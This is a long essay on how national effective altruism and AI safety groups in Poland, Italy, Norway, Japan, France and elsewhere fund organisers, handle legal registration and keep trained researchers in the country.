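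Giving habits make this harder in some countries. *Więcej dobra donation platform*, written in October 2022 by Polish organisers seeking a grant for a donation website, cites a regional survey which found that people in Central and Eastern Europe gave 3.7% as much per head as Americans. Nearly half had given something in the past year, but the average Polish donor gave only about €80. The survey attributed the low giving partly to a lack of tax incentives. Only 38 Poles had taken the pledge, compared with 634 Germans, a sevenfold difference after adjusting for population.

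Members who have money may prefer to give it elsewhere. People who have learned to compare charities will ask whether paying their group's running costs does more good than buying malaria nets. A former co-director of EA Germany, commenting on *Don't panic about democracy in EA*, said he would hesitate to join a national group that charged a fee. He would rather give to the charity he considered most cost-effective, which he thought was unlikely to be the national group.

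A CEA staff member argued the opposite in *Consider donating to whoever helped you*. Funders struggle to work out which groups are useful, but members usually know who helped them, so their donations give funders evidence as well as paying for events. The staff member accepted that this would give groups in rich countries more than they deserved. A colleague objected that student groups change organisers so often that a grateful graduate would be paying for a different team. That objection matters less for a national group that has had the same director for years.

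Members also benefit from a group whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to let others pay. A commenter on *Only a few people decide about funding for community* suggested matching members' gifts through quadratic funding, a formula that favours projects with many donors. In its standard form, each project's funding target is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. Twenty-five gifts of $4 would give a target of $2,500, while a single gift of $100 would give $100. Someone would still have to provide the matching money.

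### EA Poland's donors

EA Poland had three staff and enough money for two more months when it appealed for help in November 2023, after EAIF declined to extend its grant. The Polish community had already gone dormant twice in the previous decade. EA Poland calculated that 25 people giving $100 a month could pay for one full-time post, including taxes of 40%.

By 24 November the group had raised $18,600, including monthly gifts pledged through the end of 2024 but not yet paid. About $9,000 came from Polish members before the appeal went up on the EA Forum, and the rest afterwards. EA Poland said it now had enough for half a post in 2024, and that nine more people giving $100 a month would fund a full one. Those nine donors would bring the total to $29,400, close to the roughly $30,000 a year that a post cost. Keeping all three staff full time would have taken another $70,700.

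Twenty-five donors would be half of a group with 50 members. If two-fifths of the members were students, as in the average city group, almost everyone else would have to give. EA Poland was a little larger, with about 60 highly engaged members that August by its own count. The actual donors later gave less than $100 on average, and the cost of a post rose.

| | Monthly gift | Monthly cost of one post | Donors needed | Compared with a 50-member group |
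|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Poland's 2023 appeal | $100 | $2,500 | 25 | 50% of members |
| EA Poland's regular donors in 2025 | $70 | $3,000 | 43 | 86% of members |
| Average Polish donor to any charity | about $8 | $3,000 | about 375 | more than seven times its size |

Individual donors kept EA Poland open after its grant money ran out in early 2024, but at the end of May it was still $19,000 short for the year. A supporter linked to a crowdfunding page to raise about $20,000 for the group's career advice. By September the group had cut its staff from the equivalent of 2⅔ full-time employees to 2⅓.

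The shortage also led the staff to choose projects that would stay useful if they all had to leave, according to EA Poland (2024). They had Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* and the 80,000 Hours career guide translated into Polish. Open Philanthropy supported the translation of Singer's book, and a grant from EA Funds helped advertise the career guide. Each translation was downloaded more than 2,000 times in 2025.

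EA Funds and Anima International, an animal charity that Poles helped to found, both gave grants in 2025. Regular donors covered just over 25% of salaries that year, and one wealthy person covered about 8%. By late 2025 there were 24 regular donors, who together gave about $20,000 a year. This was only slightly more than the November 2023 figure of $18,600, though that figure included one-off gifts. After two years of fundraising, small donors paid for a little over half of one post.

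In 2023, EA Poland thought it had a more than 90% chance of finding lasting funding for at least one post if it got through 2024. It found enough for one post in 2025, but by November 2025 it had secured funding for only about 0.7 of a full-time post for 2026. It was looking for another $20,000 towards a $72,500 budget that would pay two people. Both of its 2025 grants were about to end, and it still had to raise much of its budget again every year.

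Szulc had hoped to raise 10–15% of the money for 2026 from outside EA, but had raised none of it. One co-director had stepped down in January 2025 for lack of money, and the other employee was on sick leave for four months, so Szulc ran the organisation alone during that time and put off looking for new kinds of donor. The group had created a separate career-advice brand, Dobra Kariera ("good career"), partly because it expected companies and Polish grantmakers to find careers easier to support than EA. This is plausible but was still untested at the end of 2025. A reader had suggested charging some clients for advice.

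Polish taxpayers can now also direct 1.5% of their income tax to EA Poland, at no extra cost to themselves. Polskie Radio's *Record PLN 2.3 bn directed to Polish charities via tax mechanism* (2026) reports that 16.3 million people used the scheme, which works out at an average of about €33 each. At that rate, EA Poland would need more than 900 taxpayers to fund one post, though it would need fewer if some were highly paid programmers. EA Poland expected its first payment in August 2026 and doesn't seem to have published the amount.

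### Italy starts with €2,300

EA Italy once had a full-time organiser, and later two part-time ones, all paid from international grants. In 2025 its president left for a different career and two grant applications failed. The group is now run entirely by volunteers, who launched their first fundraising campaign in mid-May 2026.

EA Italy asked for €2,300 for the year: €650 for operating costs, €1,050 for book clubs and online services such as web hosting, and €600 for advertising. The whole budget would pay for less than a month of one post in Poland. After about a month, the group had raised roughly €1,400. Fabio, a board member, puts this at 64% of the target in *First EA Italy Fundraising Campaign*, though the rounded figures give 61%. He doesn't say how many people gave. The largest gifts came from board members and supporters abroad, so the campaign shows only modest support from ordinary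 Italian members.

Fabio thinks the small community and a different culture of charitable giving make fundraising difficult in Italy, and suspects that other southern European countries have similar problems. He doesn't explain how the culture differs, but World Giving Report's *Donor Insights* says Italians are less inclined to give than the average European mainly because many distrust fundraising channels, which they see as opaque. If so, EA Italy was right to show potential donors a detailed budget. But most of the people it asked were probably members who already trusted the organisers, so the campaign can't show whether openness would persuade people who don't know them to donate.

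The volunteers also made ordinary mistakes. The donation page went up late, and their social media posts were delayed until mid-June, a month after the launch. They hoped to reach the full target by the end of June and promised to add the final result to their account in mid-July, but they don't appear to have added it.

### Thin records from Czechia and Norway

The Czech group found some private money before CEA began paying organisers in 2018, according to another commenter on *Only a few people decide about funding for community*. An organiser from Berlin asked how old the group had been, who had given the money and what had convinced them, but there seems to be no public answer. CZEA can't have been much more than a year old then. The money may have been the private donation that followed its rationality workshops in Prague, in which case the donor had good reason to think the organisers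 were competent. Neither account gives an amount, so other groups can't tell how much work the money paid for.

Irena and colleagues explain that CZEA now spends small gifts mainly on people with early projects that don't yet qualify for grants. A few hundred euros can help someone try out an idea, but won't pay an organiser for long.

EA Norway has better records of its membership. It has 300 paying members, 3.25 FTE and a budget of about 3.8 million kroner (€320,000). The membership fee is very small. In autumn 2025, students could join through Effective Altruism UiO, the University of Oslo group, for 50 kroner. If all 300 members paid that much, fees would cover 0.4% of the budget. Fees have roughly covered the cost of the annual members' meeting. To fund the whole budget, each member would have to give about €1,070 a year.

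Some Norwegian members may give more than the fee, but CEA still pays for staff in Norway. The Berlin organiser said that, as far as he knew, former students with good salaries had begun donating to the group.

One commenter on EA Norway's model compared national groups to churches, where members pay for most things and outsiders may fund the soup kitchen. If members pay for a group, they have at least decided it is worth the cost. A grant is weaker evidence of a group's worth, because a funder may want one EA group in each small country and not look for a better one.

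### Who can legally take the money

A group can stay unregistered, work through a fiscal sponsor or register as its own organisation. Staying unregistered costs nothing and suits volunteers who only need to split the bill for a room. Some foreign funders will pay an organiser personally, but the money may then count as that person's income, and the group depends on one person's bank account.

EA Philippines lost its main grant and needed several new sources of money. The organisers spent about three months on plans and applications, then waited two more for answers. Because EA Philippines wasn't registered, it had difficulty receiving money from within the country, which caused further delays. Registration would not have solved every problem, since each funder had its own timetable and the organisers weren't sure how one new funder would pay them.

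The organisers considered registering, but community members they consulted warned that staying registered would be hard. They thought they might instead find company sponsorship or government grants that didn't require registration. That seems optimistic, because companies and governments often want a receipt from a legal entity.

They also considered a fiscal sponsor and named Players Philanthropy Fund, an American charity, but didn't say what it would charge. Fiscal sponsors often keep 5–10% of the money they handle, or about $2,700 to $5,400 of the $53,500 EA Philippines raised. That is more than the group paid its part-time associate for four months. Transfers through a sponsor can also take longer, since its staff have to approve spending.

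An American sponsor can accept grants from American foundations and offer American donors a tax deduction, but it generally can't offer one to a donor in Manila. A sponsor in the donor's own country may be able to, and its staff will know the local rules. EA Poland was the local sponsor for AI Safety Poland. But a project then depends on its sponsor's survival, and EA Poland had been close to running out of money in 2023.

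A group that registers usually becomes an association or a foundation. An association belongs to its members, who elect the board, while a foundation has a board but usually no voting members. Associations therefore take more work to run. EA Norway has to invite members to its annual meeting at least eight weeks ahead, send out accounts and reports a week before, and keep a separate committee to find candidates for the board. The former co-director of EA Germany found that member meetings made an association more work to run than a non-profit without members, and that members had little influence on decisions anyway. Supporters of the Norwegian model reply that members can at least replace a bad board.

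Registering can be cheap. EA Italy is a registered association and budgets only €650 a year for operations, because volunteers do the work. Employing people costs more. EA Poland needs $3,000 a month for a post, which includes tax, compulsory social security and accounting. The employee takes home about $1,630.

Tax benefits can take much longer than registration. Polish organisers registered their foundation in 2018 and were applying for public benefit status in November 2023. They had it by late 2025, after what Szulc called a "long, low-fun, energy-draining bureaucratic process", and expected the first tax money the following August. An organiser who needs a salary within a few months can't count on a scheme like that.

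Danish charities need at least 300 members before donors can deduct their gifts from tax. The Danish donation platform Giv Effektivt was about 110 short when it published *Giv Effektivt (DK) need ~110 more members*. It hoped to secure about $66,000 in tax deductions for its donors. Membership cost 50 kroner (about $7) and was open to any EU citizen, so people in Sweden joined to help. One donor promised another 100 kroner for every new member. When someone later asked, the platform was still 34 members short. A new group with 50 members would have little hope of meeting this rule without a similar campaign abroad.

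Organisers should ask about local rules before anyone offers them a large gift. One commenter who had helped set up CEA got free advice from a local organisation that supports new charities, and thought such services were common. A sponsor probably makes most sense while the money comes from abroad and the group has no employees. Registration becomes more useful once local donors want tax relief or the group needs to hire.

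### Could a donation platform pay for the group?

A donation platform collects money for charities that its staff consider effective and often handles the tax paperwork. Organisers may hope that some of its donors will also support the local group. The Polish organisers also thought a platform would make EA Poland more credible to charities and officials, and would give members something to work on at home so that the group didn't send all its most enthusiastic people to jobs abroad.

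The Polish organisers used the results of Effektiv Spenden, a German platform, to estimate how much theirs might raise. Effektiv Spenden had collected about €1 million in its first 19 months, a third of it in the first year. Germans gave 5.4 times as much to charity as Poles, so a similar Polish platform might raise about €62,000 in its first year. A second method, based on how much Effektiv Spenden raised for each euro it spent, gave an estimate of $145,000 to $250,000. For this, the organisers assumed that advertising would work about as well on Poles as on Germans, despite the large gap in pledges. They also gave a worst case of €10,000 to €20,000 without outside funding. In late 2024 EA Poland expected the platform, Więcej Dobra ("more good"), to raise just over $30,000 that year.

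A 10% share of $30,000 would pay for one month of one post, so the platform would have to raise $360,000 to fund the post for a year. Norway's Gi Effektivt has raised about €9.5 million since 2016, or roughly €1 million a year, so a tenth of its donations might pay for one Norwegian organiser. But platforms have their own costs. Gi Effektivt had received more than $300,000 from EA Funds by July 2022, according to Leo's *GiEffektivt.no*. In France, Mieux Donner planned to spend $135,000 in its first year but spent $59,000, partly because it received less funding than it had asked for. A platform in its early years is more likely to compete with the local group for grants than to fund it.

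Taking a share also creates a conflict of interest. Donors use a platform to learn where their money will do the most good. If its staff also need to pay their friends' salaries, they have a reason to recommend the group even when they think malaria nets would do more good. Donors who discover a hidden deduction may stop giving, which would be especially damaging in a country like Italy if distrust already keeps people from donating. Even a disclosed share can leave less money for the charities, unless donors give extra.

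The Norwegian platform had a reasonable way to cover its own costs when volunteers still ran it. Stiftelsen Effekt's *A short review of the Effect Foundation in 2017* explains that donors could choose to give the platform part of their donation. A platform could offer the same choice for a local group, with the default amount set to zero, and publish how much the group receives. It would also help if people who don't work for the group chose the recommended charities.

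EA Poland avoided the conflict by handing Więcej Dobra over to Daniel Wyrzykowski, a social entrepreneur, in 2024. It is now a separate charity that raises its own money. By late 2025, Więcej Dobra had received its second grant from an EA funder, while EA Poland was still trying to raise enough for its 2026 budget.

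## Keeping AI safety researchers in the country

A group that has found money for its own organiser still can't pay the people it trains. After an AI safety course, they need a supervisor or an internship and then an employer, most of which are in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The problem is milder for other causes. Charities that fight malaria or factory farming work in dozens of countries, so a graduate in Manila or Warsaw may find one nearby, but few countries have an organisation that employs AI safety researchers.

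Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reported in 2023 that many top students on their university course in France wanted an internship in the country but couldn't find one related to safety. AI Safety Tokyo, which runs seminars mainly for professionals and academics, wrote in a funding update that many of its regular members wanted safety careers and that the only obstacle was a lack of openings in Japan.

Some of these people emigrate and some go back to ordinary work. Others take jobs making AI more capable, which need similar skills and usually pay better. An organiser of Condor Camp, a programme that looked for talented Brazilian students interested in threats to humanity's survival, had met several people who heard the safety arguments in a poorer country, moved abroad for a fellowship and ended up doing capabilities research at AI companies. These are anecdotes, and much research advances both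 safety and capabilities. But a group that sends half its graduates into such jobs may do more harm than good, wherever they live.

### Is it a failure if they leave?

Emigration matters less in AI safety than in medicine. A doctor who leaves Ghana no longer treats patients there, but a technique for catching a deceptive AI model works in every country. If the best supervisors are in London, a young researcher will probably learn more there. AI Safety Tokyo's founder, Blaine Rogers, hoped from the start to find talented people in Asia and send them wherever they could do the most good. Emigrants can also help from a distance, as Jakub Kryś did when he advised future members of AI Safety Poland from London.

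Many people can't or won't move abroad. A 22-year-old can try a fellowship in another country more easily than a 40-year-old with children at school, and Rogers found that mid-career professionals care more about job security than students do. If such a person in Tokyo can't find a safety job there, they often won't work in safety. Governments also need advisers who speak the language and know the ministries. When the most experienced people leave, those who take the next course lose the people they could have learned from.

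The Condor Camp organiser also raised the possibility that the most talented people would have found opportunities abroad anyway. If so, a group that mainly sends people abroad may be taking credit for careers it had little effect on.

Local supervision isn't obviously cheap either. If two researchers stayed in Japan in posts that cost $60,000 a year each, and each supervised two students a year, they would supervise 12 students over three years for $360,000, or $30,000 per student. That is within the $5,000 to $100,000 that a commenter on Kaleem's essay guessed it costs to move someone abroad. The supervisors would also do their own research, which favours keeping them if they are good.

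It seems fair to treat a researcher leaving the field as a loss, and a researcher leaving the country as a drawback that a group may sometimes want to accept. Organisers who record only how many people "moved into AI safety" can't tell whether any of them have left the country.

### Japan's 80 events

The most detailed account of this problem comes from Esa Koskinen, AI Safety Tokyo's volunteer director, who spent about 120 hours in 2026 collecting the budgets and grant applications of Japanese groups. Koskinen published the estimates that August in a fundraising appeal, and disclosed at the top that AI Safety Tokyo would be one of the organisations to benefit.

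People in Japan had been meeting to discuss AI safety since 2018, but the meetings became regular only when Rogers founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. He held 47 weekly study group sessions in the first year, typically with seven people, and paid for them himself because visa problems kept him from seeking grants.

That spring, the British AI company Conjecture and the Japanese firm Araya held a two-day conference on alignment. According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, 27 people from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online attendees took part. Araya then hired a researcher to work on alignment full time, and nearly 150 people joined a Slack channel. But some participants were still unsure afterwards where to look for funding. Conjecture thought the conference might lead to real research, or only to a few bright students and companies talking about the subject.

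Three years later Japan had much of both. Its groups held about 80 events in the year before Koskinen's appeal and taught ARENA, a technical course for aspiring safety researchers. Shiba AI Lab had around 35 researchers and had presented work at ICML and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. About 25 others did research independently. But outside the government's institute, the field had funding for the equivalent of only 2.5 full-time employees.

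People close to Koskinen applied for 20 to 25 grants in 2026. Only tiny requests for money to hire event venues succeeded.

When Koskinen and others asked people why they had no funding, the most common answer was lack of time, since winning one grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours. The next most common was poor odds, as applicants expected to need ten or more attempts and had seen friends fail. Many had heard only of Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, and the latter closed that same August. Some didn't know that foreign funders would consider them, and others hadn't yet worked out a clear plan. Some couldn't accept foreign grants, legally or in practice, because of visa, tax or banking rules.

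These answers are better evidence of why people don't apply than of why funders reject them. Funders often don't give reasons for a rejection, so applicants are poor judges of whether their plan was the problem. An unclear plan came fourth on the list, but funders might put it first.

Koskinen also worries about foreigners who come to Japan, do independent safety research for about six months, fail to find funding and leave the field. Koskinen knows about a dozen such people and, having spoken to roughly a third of the community, estimates the total at two to four times that. This may be too high, because a director who works in English and meets many newcomers probably knows more than a third of the foreigners who pass through. The total could be closer to 15 than to 48.

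The community also lost its best-known event, the Technical AI Safety Conference, which AI Safety Tokyo and the AI company Noeon Research ran in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025. In May 2026 Noeon held it in Oxford with a research group at the university. Koskinen takes some pride in the move but blames it on the lack of a funded community in Tokyo.

Money may be only part of the explanation. Rogers had moved back to Britain in late 2024, and *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026) lists him as a panel moderator for Noeon. Six or seven of the eight main speakers worked for British universities or for organisations with a strong presence in Britain. So the conference went where one of its founders and many of its speakers already were. Researchers leave in roughly the same way, by going where their colleagues already are.

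### What $2.1 million would pay for

Koskinen estimates that Japanese organisations need another $2.1 million for 2027, which would raise their paid staff from 2.5 to 44 full-time equivalents. A mid-career researcher in Japan earns about $40,000 a year, and taxes, insurance and accounting add another 50%, so each post costs about $60,000.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. Adding 41.5 posts at $60,000 each would cost $2.49 million, $390,000 more than the stated gap. At that rate, $2.1 million would pay for the 35 researchers Koskinen hopes the groups could hire, but not for the roughly ten support staff.

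| Extra money for 2027 | What Koskinen says about it | Full-time posts at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $426,000 | Bare minimum to remove bottlenecks | 7 |
| $1.5 million | Lower end of the range where the plan works best | 25 |
| $2.1 million | The "effective" funding gap | 35 |
| $2.49 million | Not in the appeal; the cost of 41.5 more posts | 41.5 |
| $3.2 million | Upper end of the range | 53 |

Lower pay for some posts or hiring partway through the year could explain the difference. AGI Hub, which tries to interest the Japanese public in AI risk, has $1,250 a month for its one employee, a quarter of the cost Koskinen assumes. The estimate is therefore about the right order of magnitude, but it looks low as a budget because even $2.49 million leaves nothing for computing, travel or rooms.

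The appeal also says that researchers in Japan cost 1.8 to 2.3 times less than in the United States. Koskinen compares mid-career pay in Japan with pay for entry-level safety jobs, so the saving on equally experienced people might be larger. But AI Safety Tokyo's seminars have attracted people from Google and Amazon, and a $40,000 salary would probably be a steep pay cut for them. The groups may find that mostly younger people are willing to work for the average wage.

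A bigger uncertainty is whether 44 people could do useful work in the first year. Organisations that have never had payrolls would have to hire and manage about 40 people at once, and EA Philippines lost three or four months replacing one director. Starting with ten to 15 posts would cost $600,000 to $900,000 and give funders some results to judge. Koskinen thinks a sum that small would be less effective per dollar and might suggest that no more money was coming. Even so, funders who have so far paid only for rooms are more likely to agree to the smaller sum.

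### Would a local fund help?

Koskinen proposes a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders on applicants' behalf and pass the money on, a practice known as regranting. Volunteers are already preparing the paperwork. If 20 people each wanted to apply to five funders, the non-profit would reduce the number of applications from 100 to 25, with one from each person to the non-profit and five from the non-profit to the funders.

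The arithmetic is correct, but people around Koskinen made only 20 to 25 applications in 2026, so the fund wouldn't reduce the present number. Its benefit would come from people who currently don't bother to apply.

The applications would also differ in length. If getting a grant takes ten attempts and 50 to 200 hours in total, each attempt takes 5 to 20 hours. At ten hours each, 100 applications would take 1,000 hours. If the 20 local forms instead take five hours each to write and five to assess, and the fund spends 50 hours on each of its five large proposals, the total is 450 hours. That saves a little over half the time, although the number of applications falls by three-quarters.

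Pooling also means everyone succeeds or fails together. If each of 100 separate applications had an independent 4% chance, the community would have only about a 2% chance of getting nothing. Five pooled applications with a 20% chance each would raise that to 33%. The chances aren't actually independent, because the same five funders would read all 100 applications and may share doubts about Japan. Since separate applications have brought in almost nothing so far, Japanese groups have little to lose by pooling.

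The legal argument for a local body is stronger than the numerical one. A registered Japanese organisation could receive foreign money for people whose visas or banks prevent them from taking it directly. But an ordinary fiscal sponsor could do the same without choosing who gets grants.

Koskinen doesn't discuss what happens to applicants the fund rejects. Foreign funders would probably ask the Tokyo fund about any Japanese applicant, so a rejection could count against that person everywhere, much as people feared in 2019 that a rejection from CEA would put off private donors. The field is so small that the people best able to judge applications run organisations that would apply. Koskinen says that if money is short, the plan's two research grants should be cut first, because a mix of approaches would do more good than one large bet on research. That may be right, but cutting those grants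 would suit AI Safety Tokyo better than it would suit the independent researchers.

Manifund (2026) avoids some of this by giving several people, called regrantors, separate budgets for AI safety. Four of them together gave the research group Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023. Manifund uses Timaeus's later success to raise money, so this is a favourable example, but the structure is easy to copy. A Japanese fund could have three regrantors, at least one of them living abroad, who can each approve a small grant alone. The fund should also tell foreign funders that applicants are free to approach them directly.

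This would take more staff time than Koskinen has allowed for. In the appeal, the fund's overhead is under 2% of $2.1 million, or less than $42,000. That would pay for about two-thirds of one post. Many fiscal sponsors charge more than 2%, even though they don't assess anyone.

Japan has had a similar body before. AI Safety Tokyo described the AI Alignment Network, founded after the 2023 conference, as a Japanese funding organisation. By 2026 the network had almost no budget and mainly held monthly panel talks.

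### The institute with $56 million

The Japan AI Safety Institute has $56 million but doesn't run a grant programme, which helps explain why these groups are poor. The government set up the institute in February 2024, within an agency that promotes information technology. It publishes guides for companies, helps to write international standards and represents Japan in a network of similar institutes.

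The $56 million is an extra budget of ¥8.8 billion for specific tasks. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, lists tools for checking Japanese-language output, safety guidelines for AI agents, research on robots that work alongside people, and preparations to test advanced models before release. The institute has 31 staff, including people who also hold other posts, so the budget comes to about $1.8 million per person. They can hardly do the work themselves, so the institute pays others to do it.

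Those others are mostly companies. The industry ministry, METI (2026), describes one such programme in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)の抜本的機能強化の推進*. The Cabinet Office funds the institute through the ministry, and the institute signs contracts with "private companies and others". A non-profit might qualify under "others", but volunteers without an office or payroll would struggle to win a contract to build a benchmark.

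Koskinen thinks those who oversee the institute mainly want more investment in AI. The government's documents largely support this view. METI's plan aims to raise private spending on AI, and the Cabinet Office's draft defines the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

Koskinen also says that many of the institute's leaders are still executives at large technology companies, which leaves them little time and may divide their loyalties. The institute's own overview (J-AISI, 2026) confirms this only in part. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at Sompo Holdings, which is an insurer rather than a technology company.

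A government institute can fund outside research if its government wants it to. In July 2025, the British and Canadian institutes announced a fund of about ¥3 billion ($19 million) for work on keeping AI systems in line with human values. The Cabinet Office's slides mention this fund, so Japanese officials know of a precedent, but nobody in Koskinen's circle is willing to lobby them unpaid.

The institute may be more useful as an employer. The government plans to increase its staff to 60 during the 2026 financial year and to 100 within about three years, and the prime minister has asked ministers to aim for 200. Growth from 31 to 100 would create 69 posts, well above the 41.5 in Koskinen's plan. In July the Cabinet approved a revised national plan that calls for substantially expanding the institute's capabilities, according to *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*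 (Jiji Press). The plan was revised early partly because of the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Ministries will fill some of these posts by lending officials for a year or two, and 13 such secondments were under discussion in April. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) says a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil service pay make hiring difficult. In December 2025 the governing party asked the government to let the institute pay more. Foreign researchers may also need better Japanese and perhaps a security clearance. Koskinen warns that capable people who joined ran into bureaucratic obstacles, and J-AISI's report says the institute's many layers of governance slow it down.

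Still, if the Tokyo groups helped five members get jobs there, that would be twice as many paid posts as the groups have now. Tutoring a few Japanese engineers for the job interviews would cost much less than $2.1 million.

### Condor Camp's advice to start with training

Japan is rich and has a government institute, but the first organisers in low- and middle-income countries often had neither money nor officials to talk to. In mid-2023 the Condor Camp organiser divided the recent history of AI safety in these countries into three phases, based on work in Brazil and conversations with dozens of organisers elsewhere.

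The first phase lasted until November 2022. Funders paid readily for experiments, and new projects started in several countries, mostly led by EA generalists. Extreme risks from AI sounded odd, so organisers usually presented them as part of a concern for future generations. This framing was awkward in places with urgent problems of their own, so many groups also talked about pandemics and nuclear war. There was little risk in this early work, however, because very few people were paying attention.

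FTX's collapse began the second phase. Grants slowed, and other scandals damaged the movement's reputation. Professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warned students that AI safety was like a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. Many projects paused or closed. Some got funding months later, but by then their staff had left, because people who help support their parents can't easily wait for a funder to decide.

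The third phase started around March 2023, after ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had made AI safety a respectable subject. Brazilian national news now covered warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Money was returning for projects that met a higher standard, but more people were competing for officials' attention.

The organiser's main worry in this phase was amateur outreach to government. An official who has one bad meeting with an unprepared enthusiast may turn to another lobby for good. A warning about powerful AI may also persuade a minister that the country is falling behind and should build its own. Brazilian presidents on both the left and the right have treated environmental protection as a luxury that rich countries demand of poorer ones, and the organiser expected similar reactions to AI rules.

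New organisers should begin by teaching a few colleagues, without much advertising, and ask experienced people for criticism early. They should approach people in power only after they have a track record and good feedback. The organiser admitted that this might be too cautious, since public interest could fade before the careful groups were ready. It might also not be cautious enough, if field-building mostly produces people who make AI more capable. One reader thought organisers could worry less about speeding up AI, because its potential was already widely known.

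Since 2023, governments have taken up AI safety in their own way. Kenya now belongs to the same network of AI safety institutes as Japan and Britain, and India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026. Officials in such countries now have professionals to consult, so a clumsy student group can probably do less damage than in 2023, but it will also find it harder to get a meeting. The official purpose of Japan's institute suggests that people were right to fear ministers would hear "safety" and think of catching up.

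Donors also have more money for AI safety, though little of it seems to reach poorer countries. AI Safety India's grant from CEA is an exception. In Latin America, Condor Camp shifted further towards AI safety in 2023, and the AI safety groups in Brazil and Buenos Aires already have allies at universities. Such allies help keep researchers in the country because a sympathetic professor can supervise a thesis.

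Starting with training is still good advice for a new group, but in Japan this approach has reached its limit. Organisers there built up courses, seminars and conferences over three years, and they now have many more capable people than jobs.

### France and the European plans

EffiSciences ran into the shortage of openings within about a year of its founding. French students and researchers started it in January 2022 to work on AI, biological risks and climate change, and by mid-2023 it had four employees and about 20 volunteers. Dana and colleagues, who helped run it, estimated how many people each of its AI activities had drawn into the field.

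Its best programme was ML4Good, a ten-day residential course that takes people from basic machine learning to building a small language model. Two courses had 36 participants, of whom 16 became highly involved. The courses cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each person who became highly involved, not counting staff time. Two hackathons drew 150 students and cost about €12,000, but only three students became highly involved. Talks reached 250 students, and about ten stayed in touch.

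EffiSciences counted 43 highly engaged people in total, who did as much safety work as 23 full-time employees. The French figure of 23 isn't directly comparable with Japan's 2.5, because it includes studying, writing blog posts and leading course discussions, much of it presumably unpaid, while the Japanese figure counts funded posts. Japan's 60 or so researchers might look just as impressive if their work were counted the same way.

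After the course, EffiSciences put 20 people, most of them ML4Good graduates, into four self-study groups. The online groups soon stopped meeting, some members lost motivation and nobody asked for the help on offer. Weekly meetings in Paris, with a talk and time to work together, grew from a couple of people to about 15. The write-up recommended that any future self-study groups meet a mentor at least every three weeks. Graduates who want to stay in the country need supervision soon after their training, even if a salary comes later.

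EffiSciences planned to offer its own internships, had already taken on one research intern and was exploring the possibility of a laboratory at a leading Paris university. CeSIA, a national AI safety organisation, has since grown out of it. EffiSciences also helped people in Switzerland and Germany run ML4Good. It would be useful to know what happened to the original 43, especially how many hold paid safety jobs and how many of those are in France.

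An organiser in Zurich has proposed building a European network from the bottom up. Volunteers would start city groups, the strongest would grow into national organisations, and these would eventually create an international body to find people, share materials and fund new groups. The organiser had in mind something like the Centre for Effective Altruism, but for AI safety, or the Good Food Institute, which gives each of its student groups about $1,000 a year. AI Safety Bulgaria instead started nationally. Volunteers began it in 2024 with online courses and later added meetings in Sofia.

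The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) already connects European groups. The organiser valued its work but thought it was too poorly funded to become the large network Europe needs. The proposed new body was modelled on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), partly because CEA can distribute money, but the proposal doesn't identify a donor who would give the new body money to distribute.

A network of national groups won't create research jobs by itself, but it could help researchers find them in other countries. A student from Sofia can move to Paris without a visa, but now needs one for London. If national groups kept a shared list of supervisors and openings, researchers who leave Bulgaria could stay in Europe. Researchers in Tokyo can't move as easily, because working in Seoul or Singapore requires another visa and often another language.

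### Research that suits local teams

A group with little money can rarely compete with AI companies on research that needs huge amounts of computing. It has a better chance where local knowledge helps, most clearly in testing how AI models behave in languages other than English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Tagalog or Polish, and a native speaker will notice evasions and insults that automatic translation loses.

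Governments already fund some AI safety work. Japan's AI Safety Institute took part in a joint test across several languages in 2025, and METI's programme will fund at least three datasets for training and evaluating AI. Japan's National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which the safety institute then shared with other countries under its own name. Researchers at the informatics institute and Japan's other public laboratories could supervise young people who lack supervisors. AI Safety Tokyo has asked for academics willing to take doctoral students on safety topics. A funded doctorate lasts longer than the usual grant of six to 12 months.

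Testing AI models in the local language has drawbacks as a speciality. Much of this testing concerns offensive or false answers, but the donors behind AI safety groups care most about catastrophes. AI companies can also hire native speakers directly. A small team would do better to test whether safeguards against serious misuse fail in its language, since a clear failure would interest the company, the government and the donors.

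Japan may have other specialities. Conjecture noticed that Japanese researchers take machine consciousness more seriously than most Western ones, and that many expect advanced AI to live in harmony with people. A researcher from the national laboratory RIKEN told Conjecture's conference that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible, but living alongside one might not be. Visitors found that these views made alignment harder to explain, though the same views could help anyone who wants to study AI welfare. Robotics is another natural speciality, and the government has already set aside money for it.

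Koskinen is mostly unimpressed by the institute's work but credits it with making Japan a neutral party in discussions of AI safety, which might one day help the United States and China cooperate. If so, Japan needs a few people who understand both the technology and the diplomacy, and they would be much less useful if they moved to California.

### Regional centres

Rogers hoped that AI Safety Tokyo would become Asia's AI safety hub, and Koskinen still thinks Japan could have the largest hub on the continent. Dozens of people in the field have told Koskinen they would rather live in Japan than in London or the United States if they could find funding. Organisers are also working on a shared building in Tokyo. Singapore would be a serious rival, because the group already has a co-working space there and language is less of a barrier.

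A regional centre would first help its own city keep researchers. A researcher who moves from Manila to Tokyo has still left Manila, and may find daily life in Japanese harder than daily life in English in London. The centre would do more for neighbouring countries if it supervised people where they already live. At the pay AI Safety Hungary advertised, a $60,000 budget, which the Tokyo groups would first have to raise, would cover at least one full-time researcher in a cheaper country and possibly two.
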